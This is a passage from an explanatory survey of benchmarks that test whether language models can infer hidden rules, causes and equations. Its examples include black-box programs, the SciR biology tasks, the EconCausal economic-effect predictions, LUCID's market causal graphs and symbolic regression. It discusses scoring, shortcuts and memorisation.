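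| | Quantities (rounded) | Utility, hidden function | Utility, GPT-4o's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket 1 | 87.8, 39.2, 22.6, 42.8 | 36.6 | 46.2 |
| Basket 2 | 66.2, 80.4, 68.0, 8.1 | 36.2 | 53.0 |

The black box had ranked basket 1 higher. A similar check would have caught another of GPT-4o's errors, on a program that returns the third number in a list. GPT-4o said the program sorts the list first, but in the first example the program returns 5 from the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, where the third-smallest number is 51.

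For each kind of rule, Geng and colleagues ran a Bayesian algorithm on the same observations. GPT-4o started ahead on programs and languages, perhaps because of its prior knowledge, but stopped improving after about ten observations. The Bayesian algorithms kept improving up to 100. They had an advantage, since the rules they searched were sure to include the right one.

GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries after ten initial observations. To find out why, Geng and colleagues gave the results of those queries to a fresh copy of GPT-4o as ordinary observations. This copy did worse than the one that had chosen the queries. Llama 3.3 70B also gained little from GPT-4o's queries but did better with its own. They attribute part of the benefit to testing and revising a hypothesis, as earlier studies had found in people.

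However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing queries, because the copy that chose its queries also wrote out an analysis as it went, and the other copy didn't. Such analysis helps by itself, and on formal languages, free analysis between queries raised the score from 24.1 to 34.7.

The newer *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that choosing what to observe helps less when models can revise their hypotheses whether or not they get to choose. Models watch a hidden program play a game and write code to imitate it, which they revise over five rounds. They can also write opponents designed to provoke revealing moves. The score is the average distance, from 0 to 1, between the imitation's moves and the hidden program's. Designing opponents reduced this distance from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, but only from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5, and made almost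 no difference on average for two other models. Across the twelve models tested, the best code reduced the initial distance by 34% to 72%.

### Putting formal problems into scientific prose

A black box returns clean data, while a scientist often has to extract the relevant facts from papers first. Beckmann, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *SciR*, generate a formal problem with a known answer and then write it up as a set of scientific documents. *SciR* has three kinds of problem, all set in biology:

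| Inference | Formal object | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: what follows from the premises | A tree of logical steps | Pathways in developmental biology |
| Induction: which general rule fits the cases | A rule | Interactions between drugs |
| Causal abduction: which cause explains the observations | A graph of causes and effects | Signals between proteins in a cell |

The design can make the facts harder to extract without changing the inference, or the inference harder without changing the text. Each change lowered the scores of all six models tested, and the effects compounded. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, mostly did better than ordinary models as the inference became harder.

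The scientific prose lowered scores even for systems that pass the inference to a verified logic solver. The solver makes no logical mistakes, so the drop must come from turning the documents into its input. If a model extracts everything it needs 80% of the time, a perfect solver can't raise its score above about 80%, apart from lucky answers. On an ordinary science question, all of these failures would look like bad reasoning.

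The protein problems are based on the Sachs network, a standard example in research on causal discovery. A model may have memorized some of the network's links, so generating the questions doesn't completely rule out recall.

### Control and realism

These tasks have to tell the model a great deal to make an exact comparison possible. The recommender prompt lists the four types of viewer, and the triage environment has four styles of patient. ProteinWorld names eight classes and specifies how each one behaves. In the utility problem, the model is given the formula and has to find only a few numbers. Astronomers puzzled by the orbit of Uranus had no list of possible explanations, and had to consider whether the cause was an unseen planet, an error in the observations or a flaw in the law of gravity.

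Tasks with an open-ended set of possible answers are harder to mark. For the list programs and formal languages, Geng and colleagues used a model judge to compare each written rule with the true one. RevengeBench has a known hidden program but scores only how closely the imitation's moves match that program's. The Reddit disputes have no standard except the forum's vote, and LUCID, a benchmark about financial markets, has no known correct answers.

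## Predicting the direction of economic effects

Researchers know the right answers to generated tasks because they choose the hidden values themselves. They can't do this for a real economy, so economic benchmarks take their answers from textbook theory or published studies. A study's findings often depend on where it took place. For example, a higher minimum wage may reduce employment where many employers compete for workers, but increase it where a few large employers have kept wages low. The employers' power over wages is then a latent variable, and a model that could infer it from a description of the place would have good grounds for predicting the direction of the effect.

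### Earlier economic benchmarks

*STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divided rational choice and game theory into 64 skills, generated multiple-choice questions from them, and tested 14 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) covers markets where no one has to anticipate what others will do, as when a small farm chooses between wheat and corn at market prices. A typical question gives Sophie's demand function for textbooks and their price, and asks for her consumer surplus, which is the difference between what she was willing to pay and what she paid.

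These are forward questions, but models often avoided the intended reasoning. One question asks how much more capital a wallet maker should invest, given a formula for output, three possible prices and the cost of expanding. The intended method is to maximize expected profit using a derivative. GPT-4o instead calculated the profit for each of the four options and picked the largest. In spot checks of the profit questions, every correct answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from this shortcut. When GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

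Models also solved easier problems than the ones they were given. When asked to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction, GPT-4o solved the more familiar problem of getting the most satisfaction from a given budget in about half of its wrong answers. The newest of the 27 models, o1-preview, did best on all 13 skills it attempted.

*EconNLI* (Guo and Yang, 2024) tests whether a model can tell if one economic event leads to another. In one item, the amount of hard currency per person falls, and the model must decide whether each unit of currency will buy more as a result. It will, because money has become scarcer. Half of the 1,026 test pairs are causal, and GPT-4 classified 83.6% of all the pairs correctly in January 2024. The causal pairs come from Wikipedia sentences, so the answers could have been in a model's training data.

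*EconLogicQA* tests whether models can put four business events in order. Quan and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 write the questions from news articles, then removed those with several valid orders, leaving 650. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, got 56.9% right, compared with about 4% for a blind guess. Some disputable orders seem to remain. One answer has Costco deciding to keep its roast chickens at $4.99 before it faces cost pressures in the poultry industry, but the reverse order would make equal sense.

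*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) used *STEER*, *EconNLI* and *EconLogicQA* to train a model, so later scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect training on them.

### Building EconCausal from published studies

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from effects that economists estimated with real data. The researchers started with 5,006 working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. The final dataset has 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each finding has a treatment (the cause), an outcome, the direction of the effect and a short description of the setting.

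Language models did the extraction in four stages:

1. **Finding the claims.** GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its causal claims. A claim survived if it appeared in at least two of the three lists.
2. **Describing the paper.** A model separated empirical papers from theoretical ones and summarised each paper's setting in up to 100 words, covering the period, place, people or firms, and policy background.
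3. **Adjusting the description.** For empirical papers only, a model corrected the summary wherever a particular finding came from a narrower or different setting.
4. **Filtering.** Three models from different companies scored every finding from 0 to 3 on six criteria. One criterion was that the description must not give away the answer. A finding needed an average of at least 2 on each criterion and at least 15 points out of 18 in total. This stage removed 27.3% of the findings.

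Three economics professors, two of whom co-authored the benchmark, rated 206 findings sampled before the filter was applied. They approved 83.5% of the sample and 86.6% of the findings that the filter kept. These figures imply that they approved about 74% of the findings that the filter rejected, so it discarded many sound findings for a small gain in quality. The effect labels look reliable, since the professors gave 97.6% of them at least 2 points out of 3.

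The label, which Lee and colleagues call the sign, is one of four categories:

- **+** means that the study reports a statistically significant increase in the outcome.
- **−** means that it reports a statistically significant decrease.
- **None** means that it reports no statistically significant effect.
- **Mixed** means that the effect differs between groups or specifications, or that equally central results conflict.

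### One example in three tasks

In the first task, the model receives the setting, treatment and outcome of one study and predicts the sign of the effect the study reported. The published example is about the effect of government spending on total output in the United States. The description mentions data from 1981 to 2008, spending financed by borrowing, and "monetary accommodation", meaning the central bank doesn't raise interest rates enough to cancel the effect of the spending.

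The second task adds a finding from a related study, called the source study. In the example, this study uses American data from 1955 to 2014 and reports that more government spending raises output. The model has to decide whether the same holds in the target study, the one from the first task. To make the pairs, Lee and colleagues looked for studies linked by a citation and a shared subject code, and used GPT-5.6 Luna to check that their treatments and outcomes were comparable. Three economists reviewed ten candidate pairs, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5.6 Luna's on eight.

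The third task repeats the second with a false sign on the source finding. Each pair appears three times, once with each wrong category. The model isn't told that anything has changed.

| Task | What the model sees in the example | Questions in the task | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target setting | 1,807 | + |
| 2 | The target setting and a source finding of + | 415 | + |
| 3 | The target setting and a source finding falsely given as − | 1,245 | + |

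GPT-5.2 kept its answer in the third task but didn't question the false finding. It explained the minus sign by supposing that monetary policy in the source study had offset the spending. The benchmark is meant to elicit this kind of reasoning about settings, but here the model applied it to a result that no study had reported.

### Results for 19 models

The table shows accuracy for five of the 19 models that Lee and colleagues tested in a 2026 revision of their paper. None of the 19 is among the strongest models of December 2026. The last two entries in the bottom row follow from how the tasks are built.

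| | Task 1, economics | Task 2, all pairs | Task 2, studies disagree | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 86.3% | 62.1% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.4% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.5% | 79.5% | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| Mean of 19 models | 69.0% | 74.75% | 44.27% | 58.7% |
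| Copying the source's sign | – | 70.12% | 0% | 10.0% |

In the second task, the source and target studies report the same sign in 291 of the 415 pairs, so a program that only copies the source's sign scores 70.12%. The models' mean is 74.75%, less than five points higher. On the other 124 pairs, where copying always fails, their mean falls to 44.27%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception at 80.6%.

Models may do worse on disagreeing pairs because they copy the source, or because these pairs are hard even without it. To check, Lee and colleagues removed the source and, separately, replaced it with an unrelated finding.

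| Mean accuracy | No source | Unrelated source | Related source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies agree (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Studies disagree (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

Both explanations are partly right. With a related source, accuracy is 43 points lower on disagreeing pairs than on agreeing ones. But the gap is already 28 points without any source, so nearly two-thirds of it comes from the questions themselves. Adding the related source lowers accuracy on the disagreeing pairs by 11.5 points, far more than adding an unrelated one does, which is good evidence that models rely on it too heavily. Over all 415 pairs, the gains and losses nearly cancel out, with models averaging 75.10% without the source and 74.75% with it.

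### Macro-F1 and the missing null effects

Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, a score that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. For each category, precision (P) is the share of the model's answers in that category that are right, and recall (R), in a sense unrelated to memory, is the share of that category's items that the model finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

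Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. Suppose the correct answers to 100 questions are + for 57, − for 33, None for 6 and Mixed for 4. One solver always answers +. Another answers 50 of the + questions and 28 of the − questions correctly but never answers None or Mixed. On the ten questions where None or Mixed is correct, it answers + five times and − five times.

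| Solver | Accuracy | F1 for + | F1 for − | F1 for None | F1 for Mixed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers + | 57% | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Never answers None or Mixed | 78% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

A solver that never uses two of the four categories can't exceed a macro-F1 of 0.5, however accurate it is otherwise. Llama 3.2 1B had an accuracy of 57.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.183 on the economics questions of the first task, almost exactly what it would get by always answering +. The twelve proprietary models averaged an accuracy of 73.4% and a macro-F1 of 0.485 on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a macro-F1 of 0.840 on the second task, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.617 to 0.916 because rare categories make the measure unstable.

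Models have the most trouble with null effects. Averaged over the tasks, with economics and finance counted separately in the first, they answered only 19.16% of None items correctly, compared with 77.58% of + items and 64.02% of − items. The published averages imply that None and Mixed together make up only about a tenth of the economics questions in the first task, so seldom choosing either may be a good way to achieve high accuracy.

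Whether a study reports a null result also depends on its sample size. "Not statistically significant" means that the data can't rule out an effect of zero, perhaps only because the study was too small. If the true effect is positive and twice as large as the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error), about half of such studies would report + and half would report None. A model could predict the true effect correctly and still have no way to tell which result a given study reported. The descriptions cover the period, place and policy, but needn't include the sample size.

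### Remembering the study

The correct answer is the one the study reported, so a model that remembers the paper can answer without reasoning about economics. Lee and colleagues checked for this in several ways. One was a separate test for the second task, with 101 pairs whose target papers came out after August 31, 2025. On these pairs, the proprietary models' mean accuracy was 4.7 points lower than on the main set, and the open-weight models' was 1.0 point higher.

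This is some evidence against memory as the main explanation, but it doesn't explain the best result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 90.6% to 82.2% on newer papers. With 101 pairs, that drop is about as large as the margin of error, so it could be due to chance or to the model no longer being able to recall the findings. The results for newer papers also don't separate agreeing pairs from disagreeing ones, so they can't show whether Gemini would still reach 80.6% on disagreements it had never read about. The test also used one cut-off date for all 19 models, regardless of their training dates.

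In another test, the models had to name the source paper from the description, treatment and outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author for 77.9% of 68 items. The proprietary models averaged 22.7% and the open-weight models 0.6%. Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between naming a paper and predicting its result, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the comparison rests on only 15 papers that it failed to identify. However, the five models that named the most papers, three Gemini and two Claude, also had the highest accuracy on disagreeing pairs. This may be because stronger models are better at both remembering and reasoning, but the 80.6% still can't count as clean evidence of inference.

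Models can predict economic results they haven't read. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans researchers had filed publicly before their results were known, and scored the forecasts against papers released after each model's training cut-off. Her 1,459 questions came from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised experiments. The models forecast the direction and size of each effect without web access.

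GPT-6 Astra was eligible for 862 of these questions, from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its mean squared error, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Recall of the results is unlikely to explain this accuracy, though recall of similar studies may have helped. The plans are also much more detailed than EconCausal's 100-word descriptions, and Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer plans.

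### When the source finding is false

The models averaged 58.7% accuracy on the third task, well below the 75.1% they achieved with no source. Across the three false versions of a pair, they changed their answer in 48.8% of cases. On a sample of these questions, GPT-5 models became more accurate when Lee and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from minimal to low. But raising it from low to high, or switching on Claude Haiku's thinking mode, lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7 points.

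But it is reasonable to change one's mind on hearing of a published result. Suppose that the setting alone makes a positive effect 80% likely and a negative one 20% likely, and that related studies report the same direction 85% of the time. If the source reports a negative effect, the probability of a positive effect in the target falls to

(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 41%

A careful solver would now answer −, which would usually be marked wrong. A solver that ignored the source would do better. The task therefore measures resistance to a false report more than it measures economic inference. Copying the false sign scores 10% instead of zero because that sign is the right answer for the target study in 124 of the 1,245 questions.

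Three economists, each answering ten questions per task, also did poorly on the third task. They got 23.3% right, about the same as random guessing among four categories, while the proprietary models averaged 50.3% on the same questions. On the second task, the economists scored 70.0% and the proprietary models 68.9%. Thirty answers per task are too few to rank people against models, but the economists' much lower score on the third task is what one would expect if they had trusted the source.

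### How much the setting matters

A model can succeed by inferring unstated features of a setting only if it uses the setting. Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the setting from 273 target findings, leaving only the treatment and outcome, and mean accuracy was still 67.96%. Restoring the descriptions raised it by just 5.65 points, and extending them from 100 to 300 words in a separate test added only 0.66. Models can therefore answer most of the questions from the usual direction of an effect, such as government spending raising output. Even when GPT-4o had the option of answering "Unknown" without a description, it did so for fewer than one question in ten.

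A model may get the usual direction from theory, from remembered studies or from the wording. To test whether wording is enough, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. Its accuracy was 46.5% in economics and 47.3% in finance, which they take as evidence that simple word associations don't explain the models' scores. But the classifier is a weak stand-in for surface matching by a language model. They chose its settings for macro-F1, and its accuracy in economics is lower than the 57% that comes from always answering +.

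Prior beliefs matter more where economists expect different answers. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,056 EconCausal findings for which pro-market and pro-government views predict different signs. They tested 20 models, and the proprietary ones averaged 60.8% accuracy on these findings and 74.5% on the rest. Across all 20 models, accuracy was 70.3% when the finding supported the pro-government prediction and 59.8% when it supported the pro-market one.

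That gap could arise without political bias. Where one of the two views was right, it was the pro-government view 57.7% of the time, so a forecaster with little evidence about the setting would favour that view and do better on the items where it was right. The gap shrank only slightly when Lee and colleagues matched the items for difficulty, but such matching doesn't remove this advantage. Whatever the cause of the gap, a model that could infer the direction of an effect from the setting would rely less on its prior beliefs. Lee and colleagues say that separating memory from reasoning about economic mechanisms remains to be done.

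EconCausal therefore requires little inference about unstated features for most of its items. The disagreeing pairs come closest to requiring it, because models can't reliably answer them by copying or by choosing the usual direction. But in at least 74 of the 124 pairs, one of the studies reported None or Mixed, so sample size or research design could explain the disagreement as easily as a difference between the two economies. The remaining 50 are reversals, with + in one study and − in the other. The models' accuracy on these fell by 17.3 points when they saw the source. Even for the reversals, Lee and colleagues did not label the features that decide whether a finding carries over, such as market structure or how strictly officials enforce a rule, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model identified the feature that mattered.

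## Inferring hidden structure in financial markets

EconCausal's questions have published answers, but nobody can look up the chain of causes behind a week of market prices. It often can't be inferred from the prices alone either, because different causes can move prices in the same way.

### One price rise, two causes

Suppose buyers want Q = a − P units of a good at price P, and sellers offer Q = b + P. The latent variables are a, the strength of demand, and b, the strength of supply. The market settles where the two quantities are equal, and rearranging the equations gives a = Q + P and b = Q − P.

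| Price P | Quantity Q | Demand a | Supply b | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | Demand rose |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | −2 | Supply fell |

The price rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, and only the quantity distinguishes them, so a solver could predict the price correctly and still infer the wrong cause.

Even this inference works only because the equations fix the slopes, so that each extra unit of price changes demand and supply by one unit. If sellers instead offer Q = b + dP and d is unknown, the move to a price and quantity of 6 changes b by 1 − d. Supply stayed the same if d is 1, fell by 2 if d is 3, and rose by 0.5 if d is 0.5. Observing more prices and quantities won't determine d, because a and b may have changed again each time. The data show only where the two curves cross. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*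 (2025) calls demand and supply at every other price counterfactual.

*WARNING* (2010), an article about economists' "physics envy", gives the standard solution, which is to use outside information. Changes in household income shift demand but not supply, so they reveal the supply curve. Changes in production costs likewise reveal the demand curve. If only income changed between the first two rows of the table, d must be 1.

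### How LUCID works

LUCID, released in November 2026, asks models to infer hidden causes from real news and market data. For *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng and colleagues grouped articles from the Guardian into 937 events between September 2018 and December 2025, such as interest rate rises and trade deals. Each event goes through four steps:

1. **Evidence.** The model receives the headline and summary of the first article, along with daily values of 20 financial indicators over 63 trading days. The indicators are eleven US sector funds, three share-index funds, two government bond funds, and measures of gold, oil, the dollar and expected stock market volatility.
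2. **Graph.** The model draws arrows from the event to the indicators it affects directly, then from those indicators to others, up to three steps from the event. Each arrow has a positive or negative sign and a short explanation. For an attack on an oil pipeline, the event might raise oil prices, which might in turn raise energy shares.
3. **Duration.** The model decides whether the effects will last 7 or 15 days.
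4. **Forecast.** A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, predicts all 20 indicators over that period twice, once from their history alone and once from the history and the graph. It sees the arrows and signs, but not the news, the indicators' names or the explanations.

The score is the percentage change in forecasting error when the forecaster gets the graph. LUCID evaluates a hidden structure by its usefulness for prediction because it has no true graph for comparison.

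Zheng and colleagues started with 1,375 events but dropped 412 because of invalid graphs, such as those whose arrows formed a loop, so the scores don't count those failures.

### Two ways to measure a forecast

LUCID's first measure is the mean error. For each indicator and day, the error is

|ŷ − y| / s

Here y is the actual value, ŷ is the forecast, and s is the standard deviation of the indicator's daily values from June 2018 to the end of 2023. If s is 20, a forecast of 410 for a fund that reaches 414 has an error of 0.2. The mean covers every forecast day but only the indicators in the model's graph. LUCID also reports the standard deviation of these errors.

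The second measure concerns the market as a whole. It pools the daily returns (roughly, percentage changes) of all 20 indicators and calculates their median, m, and their average distance from that median, w. These define a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme days than a bell curve does. The distance between the real and forecast distributions is

D = √((m − m̂)² + (w − ŵ)²)

where m̂ and ŵ come from the forecast. A low D means that the forecast market has about the same typical return and the same size of daily swings as the real one, even if it gets individual indicators wrong.

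The two measures can conflict. If an indicator is equally likely to rise or fall by 1% each day, a flat line has a smaller expected error than a forecast that jumps up or down by 1% at random. But the flat line has no daily swings, so it scores worse on D.

### Results for six models

The table gives the change in each measure when the forecaster received the graph. Negative numbers are improvements.

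| Model that drew the graph | Mean error | 95% interval for mean error | Distribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3.95% | +0.80 to +7.28 | −2.40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.86% | −2.51 to +4.23 | +6.12% |
| Qwen3 8B | +3.90% | +0.98 to +6.84 | +3.34% |
| Qwen3 32B | +3.32% | +0.49 to +6.31 | +0.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.51% | +2.11 to +7.07 | +3.65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.72% | −6.44 to −0.93 | +6.89% |

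No model's graphs improved both measures. Llama 3.3 70B's graphs reduced the mean error but increased the distribution distance, and GPT-5's did the reverse. None of the six models is among the strongest of December 2026, and GPT-5 and Gemini ran at low reasoning settings.

The gains are also small. Llama 3.3 70B reduced its mean error from 0.206 to 0.198, which was still the highest of the six models. Each model is scored on the indicators it chose, and some indicators are harder to forecast than others, so the highest error doesn't necessarily mean the worst graphs.

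Zheng and colleagues used two kinds of control graph to check whether the content of the arrows mattered. A shuffled graph keeps the real graph's indicators and shape but swaps the indicators' positions and assigns signs at random. A mismatched graph is one the same model drew for a different event. Llama 3.3 70B's real graphs gave a lower mean error than either control, by more than chance would explain, so they contained some information about the particular event. GPT-5's real graphs showed no such advantage in mean error, raising it by 3.95%, while one set of controls raised it by only 1.69%.

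### Why a correct graph might not help

A correct graph might not improve the forecast. The history runs up to the date of the event, so prices may already reflect some of the news. Some correct arrows are also redundant. Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Local States* that when several causes move together, a forecast that already uses one of them hardly improves when the others are added. LUCID's three share-index funds often move together.

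The arrows also don't show the size of an effect, so even a correct graph can lead to a worse forecast. Suppose a fund at 100 is about to rise to 100.5. A forecaster that predicts no change is off by 0.5. One that correctly infers a rise from the graph but predicts 103 is off by 2.5, five times as much.

A forecaster may also fail to apply information that it understands. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) gave models 71 kinds of forecasting task in which accuracy depends on written context, and asked them to explain how the context should change the forecast. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each gave a correct explanation and a substantially better forecast on only 75% of tasks. On some of the rest, the explanation was correct but the forecast did not improve substantially.

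### Calibration with hindsight

Zheng and colleagues built reference graphs for 150 events from the market movements that followed, to check that their forecaster could use a good graph. They fitted a statistical model to returns from before each event and compared its predictions with returns on the first day after the event. The two indicators that departed furthest from the predictions became the event's direct targets, and the direction of each departure set the arrow's sign. The researchers added up to three more arrows based on delayed relationships between indicators, which they estimated from 600 other events.

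| Graph given to the forecaster | Mean error | Distribution distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight graph | −13.56% | −4.72% |
| Shuffled hindsight graph | +12.09% | +0.74% |
| Hindsight graph from another event | −0.86% | +1.46% |

Good arrows improve the forecaster's results on both measures and scrambled arrows raise its mean error, so the six models' poor results can't be due to the forecaster being insensitive to graphs.

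But the hindsight graphs include part of the answer. They show which two indicators will move most unexpectedly on the first forecast day, and in which direction. No model could infer this from the evidence in the task, and a true account of the causes might be much less informative. Even with this help, the forecaster's error fell by less than a seventh.

The calibration also posed a different forecasting problem from the main test. Without a graph, its mean error was 1.18, about six to eight times the 0.15 to 0.21 in the main test, probably because the hindsight graphs single out indicators that are about to make unusual moves. The larger error leaves much more room for improvement. The calibration therefore shows that the forecaster can use a strong hint about a large move, but it doesn't show that a correct graph would help with an ordinary one.

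This makes the objection a serious challenge to the claim that the models failed to infer the market's structure. The results better support a narrower claim, that the models' graphs rarely gave this forecaster useful information beyond the price history. To support the stronger claim, the researchers would need to know how much a correct graph, drawn without hindsight, improves the forecast.

### Why a useful graph might be false

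A false arrow can also improve a forecast. Braun and colleagues give an example with a hidden process H that affects X after one day and Y after two:

Xₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Hₜ₋₂ + noise

Suppose investors' expectations about interest rates (H) affect bank shares (X) a day before they affect property shares (Y), and X has no effect on Y. Today's X and tomorrow's Y each equal yesterday's H plus independent noise. If H has a variance of 1 and each noise term has a variance of 0.25, the best forecast of tomorrow's Y has a mean squared error of 1.25 without X and 1.25 − 1/1.25 = 0.45 with X, a reduction of 64%. An arrow from X to Y would therefore be very useful to a forecaster, even though changing X would not change Y.

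*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) shows that a wrong model can predict better than the correct one. This can happen when data are limited, because estimating every part of the correct model can add more error than leaving some parts out.

Some researchers accept usefulness as the standard for judging inferred structure. *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (2023) judges a causal model by whether it correctly predicts statistics nobody has yet observed, rather than by whether it is "the true" model. *LLM as a Risk Manager* uses trading profit. It finds pairs of prediction markets in which one seems to move before the other, then has a language model judge whether an economic mechanism could connect them. This step raised the share of winning trades from 51.4% to 54.5% and cut the average loss on losing trades from $649 to $347. A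 trader may not need to know more, but the same profit could arise if a hidden common cause moved both markets.

Under some conditions, the variables that best predict another variable tend to be the ones connected to it. Braun and colleagues chose each variable's neighbours by how well they predicted it, and recovered the network of a simulated UK power grid almost perfectly. But they could observe every part of the grid and had 10,000 time steps of training data, whereas LUCID supplies 63 days of data from a market with many unobserved influences.

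### Memory of past markets

A graph can also be useful because the training data of the model that drew it included what happened. An arrow with a plus sign from the event to the oil fund is a prediction that oil will rise, and the training data may have shown that it did. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested for this kind of memory in Llama 3.3 70B, the one model whose graphs reduced LUCID's mean error. They gave it a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". Its tendency to give a direction instead of answering "unknown" fell almost to zero for dates after its training data ended in December 2023.

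Of LUCID's 937 events, 706 date from 2018 to 2023, so memory may explain some of Llama 3.3 70B's gain. Newspapers report the movements of index funds even more widely than those of single companies. Comparing the model's gain on the 706 earlier events with its gain on the 231 later ones would help to show how much came from memory.

Hiding the indicators' names from the forecaster may not prevent recall either. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that GPT-4o could recall some past levels of the S&P 500 exactly. It also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from an earnings call with the names, dates and numbers removed. LUCID's forecaster sees the actual index values. If it recognises them, it may recall what happened next, which would leave less room for any graph to improve the forecast.

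### Evidence in the graphs themselves

The graphs provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the forecaster. The same three arrows made up 98% of the direct links Llama 3.1 8B drew from events to indicators. For 87 events, it explained a rise in gold with the same sentence about investors seeking safe assets. One of those events was Russia's February 2022 announcement of a partial troop withdrawal from the Ukrainian border, when a market analyst attributed weaker demand for gold to easing tensions.

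In some graphs, an arrow's sign contradicts the model's written explanation. When a British politician refused to rule out sanctions against China, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the dollar would strengthen but gave the arrow a negative sign, which means that it would weaken. The forecaster receives only the sign, so its input would have been the opposite of the explanation.

Repeated sentences and contradictory signs are more direct evidence of surface matching than a small change in forecasting error. Repeated arrows are weaker evidence, because many shocks may really affect the same few indicators first. Gemini 3.6 Flash also concentrated 83% of its direct links on three arrows, but it almost never repeated an explanation for them word for word.

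### Markets with known causes

In a simulated market, researchers know the hidden structure and can check whether a model has inferred it. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) simulated markets with four kinds of trader, including some who follow recent price movements and some who bet against them. Acero then trained small models to predict the next order from the public stream of orders, which doesn't reveal who placed them. A linear formula applied to a model's internal activations explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the hidden mix of traders, compared with 52% to 92% for the same kind of formula applied to 22 standard statistics of the order stream.

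In Acero's markets, learning to predict led models to represent the hidden cause. But these were specialised models trained on a wide variety of simulated markets, not general-purpose language models reading the news. In a related experiment, a model trained on only one set of market conditions failed under new ones.

In *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), the model sees how a system of on-off variables responds to interventions and submits rules for the whole system. A program then runs those rules under new interventions and checks the results. There is no separate forecaster, so a wrong prediction must come from the submitted rules, whereas in LUCID it may come from the forecaster. The systems are artificial, but a simulated market could provide the calibration that LUCID lacks. Researchers could give LUCID's forecaster the market's true causal graph and measure how much the forecast improves.

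## Recovering a hidden equation from data

The hidden rule in a simulated world can be a single equation. In equation discovery, the solver receives measurements of several quantities, or takes them itself, and has to find a formula that connects them. Researchers can score the formula on how well it predicts data, how closely its structure matches the hidden equation, or both.

Computer programs have recovered equations from data for decades, a task called symbolic regression. They try combinations of operations, such as division and square roots, and keep the ones that fit the data. Textbook laws are a fair test of these programs because the programs aren't trained on physics books. Language models are trained on many, so they may recall a law instead of inferring it from the data.

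### Textbook equations

AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark released in 2020, has 120 problems, most of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The answer to one problem is E = ħω, which relates a photon's energy to its angular frequency. If the table's columns are labeled "energy" and "angular frequency", a language model can write down this equation without using the data.

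Huang and colleagues tested ten OpenAI models without giving them the data. On average, the models recalled the standard formula for 58.8% of the AI Feynman problems and 28.3% of the problems in SciLaws-Bench, Huang's own benchmark of formulas from current research.

Replacing the headings with x and y would remove the most obvious cue, but also the scientific context a researcher normally has. A model might still recognise a common form, such as the inverse-square law, from a few values.

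### Rewritten and generated equations

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues released LLM-SRBench in 2025. Its problems are designed to reduce memorisation, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes. One part, LSR-Transform, has 111 known equations rewritten in less familiar forms. For example, the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², could become v = √(2E/m). Zheng and colleagues, who built NewtonBench, object that a model can still recall the original law. In this example, it could then derive the new form with one line of algebra.

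The other part, LSR-Synth, has 128 synthetic equations. A model can't have memorised these, but Zheng and colleagues argue that they don't correspond to real phenomena. Little-known real laws would avoid both weaknesses, but they are scarce. Of two earlier collections that used them, one had only four problems and the other five.

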